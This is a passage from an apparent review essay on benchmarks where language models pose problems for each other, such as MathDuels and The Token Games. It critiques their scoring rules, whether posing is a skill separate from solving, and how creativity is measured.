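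Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour themselves. They kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. Four of the six question-writing models then did better than every other model on their own questions, and a fifth came close. Claude Haiku 3.5 had no questions left. But the filter itself produces much of this effect. Suppose two equally good models each get a random half of the questions right. If we keep only the questions that the first model got right, it scores 100% on them and the second scores 50%. A fair test would use one set of the question-writing model's answers to choose the questions, then score that model on a fresh set of answers to them.

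The distance requirement has limits too. It compares a question only with the same player's earlier ones, so six models could all ask the same 50 kinds of question. A model could also take a puzzle from its training data, as long as it hasn't already used that puzzle in the game.

### MathDuels: 19 models write 570 problems

Xu and colleagues use mathematics problems instead of code, and rate models separately as problem writers. Nineteen models wrote 30 problems each, spread evenly over six areas. Each model followed the full three-step procedure: it wrote its own instructions, wrote the problems, and then revised each one to make it harder. Each answer had to be a single mathematical expression so that a program could compare it with the solvers' answers.

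Every model then tried the problems written by the other 18. If any solver's answer differed from the author's, a verifier, GPT-5.4, was given the problem, the author's answer, and the different answers with their reasoning. It decided whether the problem had a single well-defined answer and, if so, which candidate was correct. It threw out 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559 problems and 10,062 results.

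To turn these results into ratings, Xu and colleagues fit a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing. It gives each solver $m$ an ability $s_m$ and each problem $p$ a difficulty $d_p$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

$$P(m \text{ solves } p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_m-d_p)}}.$$

A solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals the solver's ability. An author's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. If an author gets its own problem wrong, that problem counts for at most the average difficulty of the ones it got right. The overall rating is the mean of the solver and author ratings.

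This rule doesn't reward authors for separating strong solvers from weak ones. When the same solvers attempt every problem, the difficulty estimate in a Rasch model depends only on how many of them succeed. The trivia puzzle, with one success, would count as harder than the trick puzzle, with two. If the abilities of A to E were one unit apart, the difference would be about 230 points on the scale that Xu and colleagues use. The hash puzzle would get the highest difficulty if the verifier accepted it. Rewarding authors for separation would require a further step, such as checking whether the successes come from the solvers with the highest ability.

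Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall rating, 1919, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 1870, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini wrote much harder problems, and other models solved only 62.9% of them on average. The two roles have equal weight, but solver ratings span about 1,000 points and author ratings only about 600, so differences in solving affect the final order more than differences in posing.

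About 39% of the valid problems were so easy that every solver got them right. Discrete mathematics was the hardest area, with an average solve rate of 82.5%, and probability and statistics was the easiest, at 92.2%. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem full of advanced terms, and 17 models solved it. Only 11 solved another of its problems, which asked how many ways the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon can be coloured under a few simple conditions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the topology problem was easier because its terms point to the method, while the colouring problem gives no hint of where to start.

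They also tested whether new models bring harder problems, using the three most accurate solvers other than the two newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. At least one of the three failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the rest. This supports the idea that a contest can become harder as better models join. But the comparison favored the newest models, because models don't attempt their own problems. All three solvers could fail on a problem from the newest models, while only two could fail on a problem written by one of the three.

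### Checking problems without an answer key

Running code is the easiest way to check a problem, but most mathematics problems need another method. The verifier in MathDuels had to check at least 350 problems, each with up to 18 solutions, and it can make mistakes. It was also a contestant, so it judged its own problems and answers as well as the other contestants'.

To test the verifier, GPT-5.4, Xu and colleagues repeated its work on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 rejected only about 2% of problems in the main run, so a verifier that never rejected anything would have agreed with it about 98% of the time. The 97.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the two models reject the same problems. Their agreement on the right answer is better evidence for the verifier. They chose the same answer for 99.4% of the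 problems they both kept. Xu and colleagues checked the two disagreements by hand and found that each model had been wrong in one of them.

This method also misses mistakes that the author and all the solvers share, because the verifier only sees a problem when their answers disagree. The author gets no credit for posing such a problem, since everyone appears to solve it, but the method can overlook a question that was hard to answer correctly.

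Errors of this kind may not matter much for ranking solvers. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), three models each wrote 65 questions about recent mathematics papers, and no person reviewed them. The solvers ranked in the same order on all three sets. In a separate check, three models regraded the answers of 11 others on a different test. Ten of the 11 scores moved by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the other rose by 5.0 to 7.5. An author's rating is more sensitive to errors because it rests on far fewer problems, and a flawed problem that many solvers fail looks like a hard one.

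Formal verification removes most of this doubt. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) has a model write Rust programs with proofs that they meet the problem's requirements. A computer checks the proofs, so a persuasive but incorrect proof fails. But someone has to state every problem in a precise formal language, and many interesting problems haven't yet been stated that way. The proof check also doesn't establish whether a correctly stated problem is the one its author meant to pose, or whether it was worth posing.

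### Choosing difficulty or novelty in advance

Some recent systems build tests to meet a chosen target, without a contest. The system in *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a template, such as a grid on which objects move and turn. A language model chooses the settings, such as the grid's size and the number of moves. A program then generates problems with known answers, and the model under test attempts them. The first model receives the score and adjusts the settings. After ten rounds, the system keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

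The targets were scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With GPT-5 as the designer, scores on the final tests differed from the targets by an average of 5.3 percentage points for the grid problems, 9.0 for sequences of arithmetic operations, and 13.2 for simulated airline customer service. Dsouza and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, and the uncertainty on these averages is at least about as large as the averages.

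The system can produce a test of roughly the right difficulty, but people supply the templates. The designer may reach its target just by adding moves, much as extra disks make the Tower of Hanoi longer. A score for hitting a chosen solve rate would reward the designer for understanding the solver, which is part of posing problems, but would give it no reason to invent a new kind of problem.

Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also aim for novelty in *InfoSynth*. Their system has GPT-4o alter existing programming problems or combine two of them. It generates three versions at a time and keeps the two least similar to the problems it already has. GPT-4o then writes a solution and tests, runs them, and revises both until the solution passes.

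Garg and colleagues checked 100 problems from each of six collections by hand and found that 96% to 98% had correct solutions and tests. Each collection began with about 1,000 problems and took 13 to 27 person-hours to generate. The filters removed 163 to 570 problems per collection, depending mostly on the source material and instructions.

Filtering lowered the novelty of the collections, measured by how far the new problems' embeddings lie from those of the old problems. The proposed explanation is that unusual problems are harder for the model to solve, so its solutions fail more often. A rule that requires a correct solution from the proposer can therefore discourage the most original problems. Duels can do the same because they penalize invalid puzzles.

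Distance also doesn't guarantee quality, because a problem can be new only because nobody had a reason to write it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o combined a problem about rotating a list with one about sums of neighbouring elements. The new problem asks for a function that rotates a list by a given number of steps while "ensuring" that no three consecutive elements add up to more than a limit. But the number of steps fixes the result, so the function can't enforce the limit.

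### Four conditions for a better rule

A scoring rule that rewards posing good problems has to meet at least four conditions, each of which excludes a different way to score well without posing good problems. The table shows how far existing systems meet these conditions.

| System | Proof of solvability | Range of solvers | Penalty for repetition | Measure of worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
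| The Token Games | Proposer's solution must work | One opponent per puzzle | Instruction only | None |
| Absolute Zero | Computer supplies the answer | One model, eight attempts | Instruction only | Rough proxy for training value |
| PAIRED | Second solver must succeed | Two | None | Rough proxy for training value |
| SKATE | Computer supplies the answer | All players | Minimum distance from own questions | None |
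| MathDuels | Another model checks | All other players | None, but fixed quotas per area | None |
| InfoSynth | Solution must pass its own tests | None | Filter for similar problems | None |

Proof of solvability should show that someone can reach the answer from the problem alone. Showing that an answer exists is not enough, since a hash puzzle has one too. The simplest test is to require that at least one other solver succeed, but this gives no credit to a proposer that is ahead of everyone else. Letting the proposer try again without its notes, as Henniger and Poesia did after their tournament, avoids this, though the proposer may pass by thinking of the same secret again rather than by solving the problem.

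With a range of solvers, a scoring rule can distinguish the trick puzzle from the trivia puzzle, but only if it considers which solvers succeed. SKATE and MathDuels already collect the necessary results, so they could add such a rule without running new games. A penalty for repetition should cover other players' problems and well-known published ones as well as the proposer's own.

If the rule adds the scores for each condition, a pointless problem can still score well by being bizarre. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a zero on any condition makes the total zero. With the example's invented numbers, multiplying separation, distance and the judge's rating gives only the trick puzzle a positive score.

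Worth is the hardest condition to meet. Training value is measurable, but a good exercise for one model may be useless to another and boring to a mathematician. Human experts can judge how interesting a problem is better than the models tested so far. In MathDuels, dropping the problems that every solver got right would leave about 340, or 18 per author, and a panel could rate a random sample of those. That would bring back some of the human labour that these contests were meant to avoid, but rating a finished problem takes much less work than inventing one that a frontier model can't solve.

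## Is posing problems a separate skill from solving them?

A duel scores each model on posing puzzles and on solving them. If both scores rank the models in the same order, an organizer learns nothing about the models from the posing rounds that a solving test wouldn't show. Posing would still supply fresh puzzles, which helps prevent saturation, but the evaluation wouldn't measure task creation.

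### What a separate skill would look like

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a way to check whether two tests measure different traits. It requires measuring at least two traits, each in at least two ways. Suppose a school tests spelling and arithmetic, each on paper and aloud. If the spelling tests work, children who spell well on paper should also spell well aloud. Agreement between different measures of the same trait is called convergent validity.

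If spelling and arithmetic are different traits, the two spelling scores should also agree with each other more than with the arithmetic scores, which is called discriminant validity. The school needs both kinds of test because shy children may do badly at anything they have to say aloud, which makes oral spelling and oral arithmetic look more alike than they are.

Programming puzzles and mathematics problems could each be used to measure both posing and solving in language models. If posing is a separate skill, models that pose hard puzzles should also pose hard mathematics problems, and the two posing scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with the solving scores. Posing and solving could still be correlated, as height and weight are.

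### The correlations in The Token Games

The first version of *The Token Games* seemed to show that posing problems is a separate skill. Proposer scores correlated less strongly with established benchmarks than solver scores did, and the abstract described posing as "not measured by previous benchmarks". Henniger and Poesia dropped that phrase from the revised abstract, and the new correlations don't support that claim. The table gives rank correlations for the 18-model tournament, where 1 means that two scores put the models in the same order. Each correlation covers the models with a published score on that benchmark, which number between 13 and 17.

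| Benchmark | Solver win rate | Proposer win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| TextQuests (text adventure games) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.80 | 0.57 |

None of these benchmarks requires a model to pose problems. Even so, a model's ARC-AGI-2 score predicts its rank as a proposer better than its solving performance in the duels does.

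The correlation between solving and posing was 0.85 in the first version and 0.81 in the revised one. With ten models, 0.85 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.5 to 0.96, so the difference between the two figures isn't meaningful.

A single model can also change the correlation a lot when the pool is small. The first version had an outlier, GPT-5.2. An outlier's rank affects a rank correlation, though the size of its lead does not. If ten models are in the same order in both roles, except for one whose rank differs by five places, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.82. With 18 models, it falls only to 0.97.

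The correlation across 18 models also depends on which models are included. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder finished at the bottom in both roles, and without them the correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.73. Without the two models run at low reasoning effort, it rises to 0.87. Among the nine best solvers it is only about 0.43, although nine models are too few for a reliable estimate.

Qwen3.7 Max solved more of the valid puzzles it faced than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (91.5% against 85.7%), but it stumped its opponents in far fewer of its rounds as proposer (12.3% against 33.8%). Each model faced about 500 valid puzzles and posed 714, so chance probably doesn't explain this reversal. Something other than solving ability affects posing scores. It could be a skill or a habit, such as a preference for topics that opponents find hard.

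### A correction that some of the results fail

Henniger and Poesia also compared the benchmarks with three Elo ratings, for whole duels, proposing and solving, which gives 15 correlations. Across many tests, some results will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying each p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship) by the number of tests.

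The revised text states that all 15 correlations remain significant after this correction, but the appendix lists five adjusted p-values above the usual limit of 0.05. They belong to the correlations of the duel and proposer ratings with Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and of the solver rating with SWE-Bench Pro. The p-value for the duel rating and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rises from 0.0065 to 0.098. All 15 correlations do pass the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. The ratings are probably related to all five benchmarks, but the evidence is weaker than the text claims.

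The appendix also weakens the case for two skills. In the main results, SWE-Bench Pro was the only benchmark that clearly correlated more with solving (0.80) than with proposing (0.57). Henniger and Poesia cite such differences as a sign that posing and solving relate differently to existing tests. With Elo ratings, SWE-Bench Pro instead correlates more with proposing (0.72) than with solving (0.68), while the other four benchmarks now correlate more with solving. If these differences reflected two separate skills, their direction shouldn't change when the same duels are scored another way.

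SWE-Bench Pro scores correlate more strongly with solver win rates than with proposer win rates, partly because all four Claude models with a score on that benchmark rank higher there than they do as proposers. Excluding them halves the gap, leaving correlations of 0.83 for solvers and 0.72 for proposers.

### The same models in two contests

Seven models competed in both the 18-model tournament and MathDuels, a mathematics contest: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V3.2. In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues found authoring and solving "partially decoupled", with a rank correlation of about 0.59 between the two ratings. The seven models' published scores allow a small version of Campbell and Fiske's check.

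| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Posing puzzles and posing mathematics | 0.54 |
| Solving puzzles and solving mathematics | 0.61 |
| Posing puzzles and solving mathematics | 0.75 |
| Solving puzzles and posing mathematics | 0.57 |
| Posing puzzles and solving puzzles | 0.79 |
| Posing mathematics and solving mathematics | 0.61 |

The number in the first row is the lowest in the table. If posing were a separate skill that carried over between fields, that number should be higher than those in the last four rows. A model's rank at posing puzzles is predicted better by its rank at solving mathematics problems than by its rank at posing them.

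Seven models are too few to draw a conclusion, since a measured correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The contests also penalize an author's mistakes differently. If we count only valid puzzles in the duels, the two posing scores correlate at 0.64, but posing puzzles and solving mathematics then correlate at 0.68, so the expected pattern still doesn't appear.

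### Why a large gap in success rates proves little

Henniger and Poesia conclude from the 18-model tournament that "creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them". GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced but won only 38.2% of its rounds as proposer.

This gap doesn't show that there are two skills. A high jumper might clear 1.80 metres on 98% of attempts and 2.20 metres on 38%, using the same ability both times. Two tasks need different skills if different people or models do well at each, and average success rates don't show whether that is the case.

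The rules of a duel also link the two averages, because on a valid puzzle the proposer succeeds exactly when the solver fails. Solvers got 77.4% of the valid puzzles right, so proposers succeeded on the other 22.6%. If every solver had been as weak as GPT-4o, which solved only 20.8%, posing would have looked easy and solving hard, even with the same proposers and puzzles.

### Strong solvers that set easy questions

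Several other studies report a clearer separation between posing and solving. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote questions for each other, answered them and graded the answers. In the programming part, a model's solving score was its average grade on the other models' questions. Its question-setting score was the other models' average grade on its questions, so a lower score meant harder questions.

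OpenAI's o3-mini had the second-highest solving score, 79.5 out of 100, but its questions were among the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both posing and solving problems. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are decoupled, although they don't report a correlation between them.

Each model wrote only five programming questions, one in each of five runs, so the question-setting scores are noisy. Noise makes two scores look less related than they are. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise), then

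$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

If the true correlation were 0.9, and the solving and setting scores had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be only 0.54. These reliabilities are invented, but a setting score based on five questions could easily be that noisy. The Token Games ratings are much less noisy. The rankings from the three runs of the 18-model schedule correlated at 0.95 with each other.

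Another problem is that models graded the code for readability and organization as well as correctness, so a question's measured difficulty depends partly on how tidy its answers looked. OpenAI models also scored answers from their own family 9 points higher on average than answers from other families. They may have favoured their own family, or those answers may have been better. Favouritism could explain o3-mini's second place, since it was only 1.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1.

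### Models that write whole benchmarks

In *Introducing BenchBench*, a May 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan gave models a larger task. Each model received a report on existing benchmarks and had to design a new one that frontier models would fail but that could be solved in practice. If its design didn't work, the model received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again.

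Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. In its benchmark, Reimbursement Forensics, the solver gets a bundle of travel expenses, including voided and duplicate receipts, and must calculate the total to be repaid, in cents. GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' benchmarks, but its own often turned into simple checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote elegant problems that were too easy. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at creating benchmarks but worse at solving them.

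A separate skill would produce this kind of reversal, but Strange Loop Canon reports no scores, task counts or repeated runs, and calls for a larger study with more models. If each of the six models named in the post had the same one-in-six chance of success, exactly one winner would still be the most likely outcome. The results also conflict with those of the duels, where GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the best proposers. If posing is a separate skill, posing a short puzzle may take a different skill from posing a whole benchmark.

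In a larger, separate study also called *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). A panel of at least ten models then answered the 14,893 questions that passed the quality checks. Zheng and colleagues judged the question-writing models mainly by discrimination, which is high when the models that get a question right also do well on the rest of the test.

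Skill at writing questions had a correlation of only 0.37 with skill at answering them. But that figure appears to rest on just six models, the only ones that wrote questions in every subject. With so few models, 0.37 is compatible with no correlation and also with a correlation of 0.9. The thousands of questions make each model's score more precise, but they don't make up for the small number of models.

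Zheng and colleagues also found that writers with higher rejection rates tended to have lower discrimination on their remaining questions (a correlation of −0.62). They suggest that many questions that look hard are just ambiguous or wrong. The correlation depends heavily on GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rejection rate (3.5%) and the highest discrimination. Among the other five writers, the correlation is only about −0.15.

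The writers also ranked differently from one subject to another. This is evidence against a general question-writing skill, which should show up in every subject.

### Can models build a cheaper copy of a benchmark?

Some benchmarks take many hours to run, so a short test that ranks models in the same order would be valuable. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 16 hours each to build such a test for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and again for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The builders could see how seven models had performed on the original benchmark. Zhu and colleagues then used each new test to rank those seven models and three others that the builders hadn't seen.

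The main measure is the share of model pairs that the new test ranks in the same order as the original. A random ranking would get about half of the pairs right. The best result was 68.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, and five of the ten tests scored below 50%. A random ranking of ten models would score at least 68.9% about 8% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent random rankings would do so is about 56%, so even the best result may be luck.

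Zhu and colleagues suggest that skill at building benchmarks is closely related to skill at coding and research, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best rankings and are strong at both. But GPT-5.4's test had the highest share of correct pairs for SWE-bench, 61.9%, and a below-chance 46.7% for Terminal-Bench. With five builders and such uneven results, the study can't show whether the skills are separate.

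It also measures a different kind of task creation than a duel does. A builder succeeds by reproducing an existing ranking of models, so a test that revealed a real difference the original had missed would lower the builder's score.

### Knowing one's own limits

Posing scores also depend on a third ability, self-knowledge. Henniger and Poesia consider this dependence a strength of the format, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

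A model's proposer win rate is the share of its puzzles that are valid multiplied by the share of those valid puzzles that the opponent fails to solve. The table shows both shares for six entries in the 18-model tournament.

| Model | Puzzles that are valid | Valid puzzles that stump | Proposer win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 33.6% | 28.3% | 9.5% |
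| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 29.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 75.6% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Valid puzzles from GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash stumped opponents about equally often, but Gemini's proposer win rate was much lower because more than half of its puzzles were invalid. GPT-5.5 had the same problem at low effort. If the same share of its puzzles had been valid as at full effort, it would have won about 26% of its rounds as proposer, enough for fifth place.

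Across all 18 models, the share of puzzles that are valid and the share of valid puzzles that stump solvers have a rank correlation of only 0.25. Solving ability has a correlation of 0.57 with the first and 0.72 with the second. Both parts of the posing score are therefore more closely related to solving than to each other, which is hard to reconcile with a single posing skill.

The share of valid puzzles is an imperfect measure of how well a model estimates its own abilities. A model may estimate them accurately and still make an error in a long multiplication. It can also avoid invalid puzzles by posing trivial ones, so we can't tell whether Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its abilities well or merely posed easy puzzles.

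Across all models, the share of invalid puzzles rose from 22.5% in the first round of a duel to 27.7% in the last. This may be overconfidence, but the history may also have left out invalid puzzles, as it does in the pseudocode.

### A study that could separate the three

To separate solving, posing and self-knowledge, researchers would need to measure each one independently. They could measure solving by giving every model the same problems, written by people or by models outside the study.

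To test posing, the models could run code while they write problems, so that arithmetic slips no longer spoil a good idea. A fixed panel of solvers would then attempt the problems. The panel should exclude the models under test, because a model in a duel never solves its own puzzles, which slightly raises the solve rates of the models that pose the hardest ones.

For self-knowledge, each model could look at a common set of problems, estimate its chance of solving each one, and then try them all. If $p_i$ is the estimate for problem $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score over $n$ problems is

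$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A model that solves half the problems scores 0.41 if it always forecasts a 90% chance of success and 0.25 if it always forecasts 50%. A common set of problems matters because a model that made forecasts only about its own puzzles could get a nearly perfect score by writing trivial ones.

The researchers would have to take all three measurements in at least two fields, such as programming puzzles and mathematics, and test many more models than any of these studies did. They would need roughly 50 models for the difference between correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 to be twice its standard error. In practice they would need more, because models from the same company resemble each other.

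An experiment could test whether posing and solving are separate skills with fewer models than a correlational study needs. Researchers could train one copy of a model only to solve problems and another only to pose them, then test both copies in both roles. If each copy improved about equally in both roles, posing and solving would probably rest on the same ability. Improvement only in the role each copy had trained for would be much better evidence of two skills than a correlation between models that differ in many other ways.

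## How is creativity measured, and how well do the measures work?

A model could be good at writing hard puzzles without being creative, just as a teacher can write hard exam questions that contain nothing new. To support the claim about creativity, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on who won the duel. Psychologists have developed several creativity measures for people, and AI researchers have adapted some of them and invented others.

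### What counts as creative

In *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012), the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the usual two-part definition to work from the 1950s and stated it as "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Effectiveness covers usefulness, fit and value, so a proof can be effective by being correct and a joke by being funny. This is the most widely shared definition, but Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) that researchers in psychology, design and computing have never fully agreed on it.

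The definition also leaves open who the product has to be new to. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who works out Pythagoras' theorem without having seen it is creative in the psychological sense, although the theorem is ancient. This sense is hard to apply to a language model, because a puzzle it seems to have rediscovered may have been in its training data.

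Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. A puzzle asking for a quine that is also a palindrome would do this. Exploring means searching an established style or set of rules for possibilities that nobody had noticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle about a palindrome that stops being one in capitals explores Python's rules for text. Transforming changes the rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at new geometries. A duel allows plenty of combining and exploring, but a proposer can't change what counts as a puzzle, because every puzzle has to be a function that returns true or false.

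### Tests and panels

Divergent-thinking tests require many answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, developed by the psychologist J. P. Guilford, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Raters count the ideas (fluency), count the categories they belong to (flexibility) and score how unusual the ideas are (originality). Suppose Ana suggests building a house, a wall and a shed, while Ben suggests a doorstop, a hammer and red pigment. Both have a fluency of three, but Ana's flexibility is one and Ben's is three.

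Fluency, the number of ideas produced, reveals little about a language model's creativity because a model can list a thousand uses for a brick on request. For this reason, *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) does not score fluency. It also leaves out elaboration, a score for detail that a model can raise by writing more.

Teresa Amabile proposed a different approach in 1982, the Consensual Assessment Technique. Experts in a field independently rate a set of products for creativity, using their own sense of the word instead of a list of criteria. The average of their ratings is the product's score. If the ratings of two experts typically have a correlation of $r$, the average of $k$ experts has a reliability of

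$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.4$, the average rating of five experts has a reliability of 0.77, and that of ten experts has a reliability of 0.87. A panel's average can therefore be reliable even when its members often disagree, but averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, compared individual raters with a panel. They asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. A panel had already rated the same solutions for originality. The new ratings correlated with the panel's at only 0.44 to 0.47. Ratings from two small language models correlated with the panel's at 0.60 and 0.67, and at 0.74 and 0.76 when the models were given three rated examples.

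The models may not have judged the solutions the way people did, though. Raters also scored how rare each solution was, how far it was from everyday ideas, and how clever it was. In the human ratings, no two of these scores correlated above 0.67. When the models were given examples, their scores correlated with originality at up to 0.99, as if each score reflected the same overall impression.

### Finding a problem

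Most creativity tests give people a problem to solve. Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wanted to study how people find problems, and in *The Creative Vision* (1976) they describe an experiment with 31 art students in Chicago. Each student chose some of the 27 objects on a table, arranged them on another table and drew the result. The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely the student examined them and how unusual the chosen objects were. Art experts then rated the drawings.

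Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that the experts found more original. They also tended to be more successful as artists seven years later. The sample was only 31 people, small enough for chance alone to produce a correlation of about 0.35. But the study measured how the students arrived at a problem separately from how well they solved it. The score in a duel depends only on the finished puzzle, so it doesn't distinguish a proposer that considered twenty ideas from one that wrote down its first.

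Mathematics teachers also use problem posing to assess students. In 1996, Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai gave 509 middle school students a short story in which three people share the driving on a trip, with facts about how far each one drove. The students had to write questions that could be answered from those facts. They also solved eight fairly complex problems. Good solvers posed more mathematical problems, and more complex ones, than poor solvers did. This matches the link between posing and solving in the duels, but it doesn't show that good solvers are more original, because a question that takes four steps to answer can still be a standard textbook question.

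### How automatic measures work

Panels are slow and expensive, so AI researchers have looked for measures that a program can compute. One kind compares a text with what is already on the web. Wang, Huang and colleagues measure novelty as the share of a text's four-word sequences that don't appear in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. A ten-word sentence has seven such sequences, so if five are missing from the Pile, its novelty is 5/7, or 0.71. The Creativity Index is similar, but averages over several sequence lengths.

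Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. A fresh metaphor raises it, and so does a typing error.

SKATE uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, to keep a player from repeating itself. Embeddings can capture similarity of meaning even when the words differ. The distance between two texts is usually calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

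Tan and colleagues measure how many different ideas a model considers. They sample ten possible next steps in a solution and group together those that mean the same. If group $i$ has probability $P_i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i.$$

Ten rewordings of one idea have an entropy of 0, while five equally likely ideas have an entropy of 1.61. This entropy is close to what psychologists call flexibility. Calculating it doesn't require a collection of existing texts, but it can't show whether the ideas are good or new to anyone.

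Finally, a language model can rate an output directly. This is the only one of these methods that is meant to assess originality and value together.

### Multiplying novelty and quality

Suppose puzzle A is a flawless version of a familiar type and scores 1.0 for quality and 0.1 for novelty. Puzzle B has a fresh idea but is clumsy, and scores 0.5 for both.

| Puzzle | Quality | Novelty | Average | Product |
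| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A has the higher average and B has the higher product. The product fits the standard definition better because it is zero whenever either score is zero.

But the product depends on where the novelty scale starts. If a different measure added 0.5 to both novelty scores, A's product would be 0.6 and B's 0.5, so A would rank higher. Both averages would rise by 0.25, so their order would not change. A product therefore makes sense only if a novelty score of zero means nothing is new.

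*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a product to score solutions to 1,859 programming problems. The benchmark has one part for combining and another for exploring, following Boden. To make a combining problem, GPT-4.1 merges code from different fields into one working program, then writes the problem that the program solves. To make an exploring problem, one model bans the method used in another model's solution. The solver has to find a different method, which the first model also bans, and this repeats until the solver fails.

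A solution's quality is 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Its novelty is its distance from an ordinary solution or, in the combining part, its average distance from the source programs. For programs $u$ and $v$ with embeddings $e_u$ and $e_v$,

$$\text{novelty}(u,v) = \big(1-\cos(e_u,e_v)\big) + \left(1-\frac{|G(u)\cap G(v)|}{|G(u)\cup G(v)|}\right),$$

where $G$ is the set of four-character sequences in a program. If the cosine is 0.8 and the programs share 100 of their 400 distinct sequences, the novelty is 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95. Most of this comes from the spelling of the code, which can change when someone only renames the variables. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues chose embeddings that largely ignore such edits, but the other half of the formula doesn't.

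Correctness affects the creativity scores much more than novelty does. On the combining problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed 36.4% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B passed 9.2%, but their average novelty was almost the same, at 1.64 and 1.56. Their creativity scores were 0.509 and 0.168, so nearly all of the apparent difference in creativity comes from programming skill. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were correct more often, but their novelty stayed flat or fell.

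Experts who ranked a sample of the solutions mostly agreed with the automatic ranking (rank correlation 0.78). This supports the measure for code, where a program can test whether a solution works. But the experts ranked solutions to given problems, and *CreativeBench* doesn't score the models that create the problems. Neither does the earlier *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024), which uses problems from Codeforces.

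### Four measures in three fields

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the common measures can distinguish creative work from uncreative work. For writing, they compared film plots by people with plots by language models. For problem solving, they compared unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional ones. For research, they compared the introductions of accepted and rejected submissions to a machine learning conference, after matching the papers on soundness and presentation.

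The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, calculated from their published averages. A positive number means the measure gave the creative group the higher score. A gap of 3 separates the groups almost completely, while a gap of 0.1 barely separates them.

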